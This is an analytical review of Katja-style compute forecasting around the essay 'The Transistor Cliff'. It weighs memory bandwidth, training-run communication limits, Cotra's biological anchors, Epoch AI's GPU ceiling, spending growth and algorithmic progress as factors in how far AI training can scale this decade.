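Memory bandwidth rose 11-fold in the six years from the A100 to Rubin, or about 50% a year. Constantin assumed 19%. Rubin has eight stacks of memory to the A100's five, and each stack has twice as many connections, which together account for a factor of 3.2. Faster signalling on each connection accounts for the remaining factor of 3.4, and none of these changes required taller stacks.

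Part of the gain comes from joining two dies in one package, which also doubles the arithmetic. Bandwidth per die has still grown 3.3 times since the H100, as much in four years as the essay allows for seven. Memory bandwidth has not fallen further behind 16-bit arithmetic since 2022. With 4-bit numbers throughout, Rubin would need about 400 tokens, far fewer than Falcon's slices held.

### Communication, delay and batch size

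Memory inside each chip is therefore unlikely to stop training runs from growing this decade. Traffic between chips is a more plausible limit, because all copies of the model must combine their corrections to the weights after every batch, and chips that share a layer must exchange results far more often.

Finishing a bigger training run in the same time takes more chips, which usually means each chip works on smaller pieces, and smaller pieces are less efficient. Multiplying two d-by-d matrices takes about 2d³ operations but only 3d² memory reads and writes. Halving d cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter, so below some size, moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic.

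Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month training runs. With H100s in groups of eight and ordinary network links between the groups, utilization starts to fall noticeably at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The limit for A100s is slightly higher, at 3 × 10²⁸, because arithmetic speed improved more than connection speed from the A100 to the H100. If all the H100s could communicate as fast as those within a group, the limit would rise to 4 × 10²⁹. Nvidia has moved some way in that direction by enlarging the group from 8 chips to 72.

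Past this point, a developer can still train a bigger model by wasting more of each chip's time. Delay, or latency, sets a firmer limit, since a network must work through its layers in order and finish one update before it starts the next. Epoch AI assumes 20 training tokens per parameter, two matrix multiplications per layer, and a pass forwards and backwards for each update. This gives

parameters ≤ (training time × batch size) ÷ (80 × layers × delay per multiplication)

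If training lasts three months, with 4 million tokens per batch, 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds, the largest possible model has about 400 trillion parameters and takes around 2 × 10³¹ FLOP to train. Each update would take about 4 milliseconds, and adding chips could not shorten it.

Larger batches would relax both limits, because they mean fewer updates and more work to share out. But they stop being useful at some point. A batch gives an estimate of the best direction in which to change the weights, and once that estimate is precise, averaging over more tokens adds little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use an approximation by Sam McCandlish and colleagues:

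improvement per update = maximum improvement ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ batch size)

A batch equal to the noise scale achieves half of the possible improvement, and doubling the batch raises this only to two thirds. The noise scale grows as a model gets better, so better models can use bigger batches, but how much bigger is an open question. The main simulation assumes that batch size grows with the sixth root of compute, so a run 1,000 times larger could use a batch about three times larger. If batch size grows with roughly the cube root, as researchers at DeepSeek reported, the drop in utilization comes later, at 3 × 10³³ FLOP, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider rather optimistic.

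A few days before the paper appeared, Zhang and colleagues published another estimate, in which batch size grows with the 0.47th power of the number of training tokens. According to Epoch AI, this moves the drop to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. These differences are so large that 2 × 10²⁸ is better read as a cautious estimate than as a hard limit. But the simulation is optimistic in other ways, such as assuming that chips never fail. Money may run out first anyway, since a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

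Even the cautious figure is about 950 times GPT-4's compute. Constantin's compute trend would therefore only just approach it by 2030.

### The largest runs since GPT-4

The table compares Epoch AI's estimates for some large models with these limits, using GPT-4 as the baseline. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative.

| Model or limit | Compute (FLOP) | Relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
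| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (2023) | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 |
| **Essay's memory limit for 2030** | 6.3 × 10²⁵ | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 7 |
| **Essay's memory limit for 2040** | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 17 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 24 |
| **Essay's compute trend for 2030** | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 631 |
| **Utilization starts to fall (H100s)** | 2 × 10²⁸ | 950 |

Gemini 1.0 Ultra came close to the 2030 limit within months of the essay. In February 2025, Grok-3 became the first model that Epoch AI puts above 10²⁶ FLOP, well past that limit. Grok 4 passed the 2040 limit a few months later. Restoring the missing factor of two would raise the 2040 limit to 36 times GPT-4's compute, which no known run has reached, but the 2030 limit would still have been passed. The compute estimates would have to be badly wrong for the 2030 limit to have held, since the estimate for Grok 4 is eight times that limit.

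OpenAI's release of a model called GPT-5 in August 2025 is weaker evidence against Constantin than the model's name suggests, because she used "GPT-5" to mean a jump in scale like the earlier ones. The news site Transformer reports that each previous GPT generation used roughly 100 times as much compute as the last, and that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern. It actually used less compute than GPT-4.5.

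Memory was probably not the reason GPT-5's training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI could have put more compute into GPT-5's post-training but, because of competition, chose not to take the time. It also estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5.

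A fairer test is whether anyone trains a model with 68 times GPT-4's compute, the same increase as from GPT-3 to GPT-4. That would take about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly three times as much as Grok 4, which was still the largest known run in Epoch AI's records in September 2026. Developers disclose little about compute, so someone may already have trained such a model.

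## How does the essay differ from compute-based forecasts, and how was it received?

"The Transistor Cliff" covers one of the main inputs to forecasts of when human-level AI might arrive, but makes no such forecast itself. The best known of these forecasts is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Her method, biological anchors, estimates when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

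### From computing power to a date

Cotra first estimated how much compute the training would take with 2020 algorithms. Nobody knows this number, so she looked for comparable processes in biology. If a brain does about 10¹⁵ operations per second, a person who has lived for a billion seconds, or 32 years, has used 10²⁴ operations. At the other extreme, Cotra put the total for all nervous systems in evolutionary history at about 10⁴¹. She gave most weight to estimates in between, based on the compute needed to train a neural network that does about as much computing as a brain.

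Three more quantities determine what a developer can afford in a given year:

affordable compute = spending × price-performance × algorithmic gain

Price-performance is the number of operations a dollar buys, and the algorithmic gain is how much more each operation achieves than it did in 2020. The forecast date is the year when affordable compute reaches the requirement. Because the requirement is so uncertain, the method assigns probabilities to a range of dates.

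Cotra assumed that price-performance doubles about every 2.5 years, that better algorithms halve the compute needed every two to three years, and that the largest training budget grows from $1 billion in 2025 to around $100 billion in 2040. A dollar bought roughly 10¹⁷ operations in 2020. If both doublings take 2.5 years, hardware and algorithms each improve 256-fold by 2040, and $100 billion then buys the equivalent of

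10¹¹ × 10¹⁷ × 256 × 256 ≈ 7 × 10³² operations

A requirement of 10³³ would therefore put the date at about 2040. With a requirement of 10³⁵ and no further growth in spending, it would be about 2049. In 2020, Cotra's median was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to around 2040.

Her forecast already assumed that hardware progress would end. According to Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, she considered smaller transistors, specialized chips and cheaper manufacturing together, and expected price-performance to level off about six orders of magnitude above its 2020 level. That is 20 doublings, which would take 50 years at her rate. Progress would therefore continue until about 2070, so the ceiling has little effect on a median of 2050. The slow doubling rate matters more, because it gives only a sevenfold improvement between 2023 and 2030.

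In a 2026 review, Scott Alexander judged that Cotra had been right to bet on compute but that her dates were too late, mainly because algorithms had improved much faster than she assumed, an error unrelated to transistors.

### Epoch AI's ceiling for GPUs

Epoch AI's 2022 GPU model deals only with the hardware term. Epoch studied 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that two features, transistor size and the number of cores, were enough to predict speed. Cores here are the small arithmetic units inside a chip, not whole processors as in Constantin's formula. Epoch then extended both trends until each met a limit. In the model, transistors stop shrinking somewhere between about 0.7 and 3 nm. After that, designers can still add cores by building each from fewer transistors, but only down to roughly 600,000 per core, the lowest number seen in past GPUs.

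The median dates for these two limits are 2030 and 2033, and Epoch AI expects progress to stop between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The real uncertainty is wider than this range because the model assumes that transistors keep shrinking at their old pace until they hit the limit, and it leaves out stacked chips. It also measures transistor size by the name of the process node. Epoch AI found that the two had moved together in the past, but this may not hold for nodes whose nominal size shrinks faster than their actual features.

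The ceiling also doesn't limit training speed, because it covers 32-bit arithmetic and excludes tensor cores, the matrix units that perform most of the computation in AI training. Nvidia's H100 does about 0.067 petaFLOP/s on the measure Epoch AI used, so the ceiling is 1.5 to 15 times that speed. Using its tensor cores at 16 bits, the H100 already does 0.99 petaFLOP/s, the top of the projected range.

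Epoch AI converts the ceiling into 10²² to 10²³ operations per dollar, which appears to be a mistake. One such GPU would do that many operations in three years, so the figure is right only if the GPU costs $1. If it costs $10,000, a dollar would buy 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations, at least 10,000 times fewer than Cotra's ceiling.

*The Transistor Cliff* cites this model for the claim that smaller transistors and extra cores explain most of the growth in GPU speed. Constantin does not adopt the model's ceiling, and her own projections are much higher. The table compares the hardware assumptions for 2023 to 2030. The comparison is rough because speed and price-performance are different measures.

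| Assumption | What improves | Improvement by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Constantin's scenarios | Peak speed | 128 times |
| Constantin's stated doubling every two years | Peak speed | 11 times |
| Cotra's doubling every 2.5 years | Price-performance | 7 times |
| Epoch AI's GPU ceiling | 32-bit speed, compared with an H100 | 1.5 to 15 times |

The essay and the compute-based forecasts both expected hardware progress to slow, and Constantin's figures for this decade are the most optimistic in the table. They disagree about what can make up for slower hardware. In Cotra's method, money and algorithms can replace hardware gains one for one, because the method multiplies the three terms together. Constantin assumes that laboratories are limited more by time than by money, and treats better algorithms as a less predictable source of progress that might take over when scaling ends.

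### Can money replace better chips?

Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, cites an Epoch AI estimate that price-performance improves 1.39 times a year after inflation. Nesov's own comparison of H100 systems with their Blackwell successors gives 1.42, so 1.4 is a reasonable figure. Over seven years,

1.4⁷ ≈ 10.5

The essay's compute trend is a rise of 631 times by 2030. Hardware supplies 10.5 of that, and spending must supply the rest:

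631 ÷ 10.5 ≈ 60 times

Spending on the largest run would have to grow by a factor of about 1.8 a year, or 2.5 if chips stopped getting cheaper. If the largest run cost $100 million in 2023, the largest in 2030 would cost $6 billion in the first case and $63 billion in the second. A complete halt in hardware progress would make continuing the trend about ten times as expensive by 2030, but would not by itself rule it out.

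Constantin says that keeping up the trend would take many more chips and cost far more. She also allows that investment might speed up once products built on language models became popular.

Spending did rise. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's revenue from computing products grew from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 to $102.3 billion two years later. Tom's Hardware put the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at about $410 billion in 2025. Fortune reported in October that the four companies planned to spend as much as $740 billion in 2026. That would be up to 1.8 times the 2025 total, the same yearly growth as in the example, although not all of the money goes to AI.

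The laboratories' own spending rose faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These totals include research and serving customers, so they are a poor guide to the cost of any single training run.

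Chip production kept up with spending. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from about six in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's Rubin chips. At 2.5 times a year, computing power would grow about 610 times in seven years, almost exactly the essay's compute trend. If supply kept growing at this rate, the largest training run could follow that trend without using a bigger share of the world's new chips.

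Laboratories' compute could also grow faster than total supply for a while if they took a larger share. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that most of the world's AI compute probably goes elsewhere. But there is a limit to how large their share can get, and capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI thinks that speeding up the build-out beyond this level would require dramatic economic changes. Even the present pace looks hard to sustain, because four more years of growth at 1.8 times a year would take annual spending to more than $10 trillion, about a third of current US GDP.

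By 2024, forecasters who asked whether scaling could last were looking at different obstacles from Constantin's. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* examined electric power, chip manufacturing capacity, training data and delays within a training run, but not transistor size. It concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, nearly 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, would probably be feasible by the end of the decade.

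### Better algorithms and small models

The same arithmetic works for algorithms. Cotra's rate of progress, a halving of the compute needed every 2.5 years, is worth a factor of seven between 2023 and 2030. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, seven years give

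2^(84/8) ≈ 1,400 times

which is more than the whole increase in compute that the essay's trend projects. The estimate is uncertain (the authors' range for the halving time is 5 to 14 months), and even the slow end gives a factor of 64. The gains are also not fully independent of hardware, since researchers need compute to find and test new methods.

Constantin discusses algorithms mainly as a route to small models. Her chief example is Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters that performed much like GPT-3 and took three hours and less than $100 to train. That price covers only the last step, fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on examples generated by an OpenAI model. It excludes the far higher cost of training those two models. Meta had trained LLaMA on a trillion tokens, which took about 4 × 10²² FLOP by the rule of six operations per parameter per token, or about a seventh of GPT-3's compute.

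Constantin noted that smaller models were less flexible than larger ones and did worse at tasks that needed robust reasoning. She expected "a Cambrian explosion of 'little AIs'", each good at a task for which somebody had collected the right data. She thought large models might keep improving alongside them, or the incentive to build ever bigger ones might fade.

Cheap models did spread. Epoch AI finds that the cost of getting a fixed level of performance from a language model has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. This drop reflects better chips and thinner profit margins as well as better algorithms.

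But general models took over much of the work that Constantin expected to go to specialized ones. Biology is a good test, because it has some of the most successful specialized systems, such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold. According to Epoch AI, 17% of biology preprints now acknowledge using a language model, nearly as many as acknowledge specialized AI tools. Open models also haven't overtaken those of the big companies, although a leaked Google memo that Constantin mentions had suggested they might. In October 2026, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities.

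The laboratories' bills show that the incentive to buy more compute has not faded either. Falling costs seem to have made models useful for more things, and companies responded by buying more chips.

### Responses to the essay

The essay drew little public comment. Scott Alexander gave it a few sentences in his Astral Codex Ten post about the *Asterisk* issue, presenting it as a question: "how sure are we that we can keep decreasing compute costs indefinitely?" This framing is closer to Cotra's way of thinking than to Constantin's, since Constantin's scenarios are about speed more than cost.

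Two readers discussed the subject in the comments. One praised Constantin's choice of topic and the depth of her treatment, but wanted more on memristors and on neuromorphic computing, which imitates how neurons signal to each other. This reader expected both to help the industry get past the limits it faces around 2030. Neither technology has visibly affected AI training so far.

The other reader did not name the essay, but complained about people who identify Moore's law solely with Gordon Moore's 1965 paper. According to this reader, the phrase dates from 1975 and covered several trends at once, as transistors became smaller, used less power and switched faster. The reader added that people began to argue about what the law meant only after the speed gains ended around 2005. The complaint applies to Constantin, who defines the law by transistor count and price, but it does not damage her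 argument, because she also notes that clock speeds have been flat since 2004. Under the broader definition, Moore's law failed several years before the 28 nm node.

No forecaster or chip engineer seems to have published a detailed rebuttal.

### A slowdown caused by money

In May 2025, Nesov made a separate case for a slowdown, without mentioning Constantin. In her pessimistic scenario chips stop improving, whereas Nesov assumes they keep improving at the usual rate and considers what happens when budgets stop growing.

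OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 24,000 A100s, which together could do 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The system that OpenAI and its partners were building in Abilene, Texas, for 2026 would do about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, roughly 160 times as much. That is an increase of 3.55 times a year over four years, and most of it comes from spending. Nesov estimates the cost of a leading training system at $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024 and $22 billion to $28 billion in 2026. At the same pace, it would reach $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov calls borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which Nesov thinks nobody will pay unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

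Once budgets level off, compute grows only as fast as price-performance, at 1.4 times a year. Training systems would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. Repeating that at the slower rate takes

ln 2,000 ÷ ln 1.4 ≈ 22 years

or until about 2050. Nesov adds that natural text will also run short at around the same time. A mixture-of-experts model trained with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP might need 1,400 trillion tokens. Developers might have 100 trillion and would have to repeat them 14 times.

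Commenters questioned both the date and the size of the slowdown. One expected a shortage of chip factories around 2028 even if funding continued. They also thought AI progress would lag behind compute, so that a slowdown in 2029 would become obvious only in 2031 or 2032. Another commenter split compute growth into chip efficiency, chip production and the share of chips used in one training run. Efficiency and production would keep growing after the share stopped rising, so compute would grow by a factor of 1.56 a year instead of 1.4. At that rate, the next 2,000-fold increase would take about 17 years.

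Competition could also cut Nvidia's profit margins and make chips cheaper for buyers. Nesov replied that even removing 60% of a system's cost would save less than three of the 22 years, because such a cut can happen only once.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, raised the more basic question of why price-performance should keep improving at all. Todd suspected that each further gain takes exponentially more research, and that chip companies pay for this research out of sales. If spending on AI chips levels off, the companies' research budgets will too, and hardware gains could drop to nearly nothing, in which case compute would hardly grow.

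Nesov answered that 1.4 times a year was a reference point for discussion, not a confident prediction. Nesov wrote that the number of transistors per die had mostly stopped growing, but price-performance had kept to its trend, and the reasons for such trends had always been hard to identify in advance. If that trend did stop, Nesov added, the slowdown after 2030 would be worse than the post described. Todd acknowledged that sales of phones and other products might fund enough research to keep transistors improving. Nesov pointed out that advances in chipmaking take many years, so the effect of this decade's spending on the chips of the 2030s has yet to appear.
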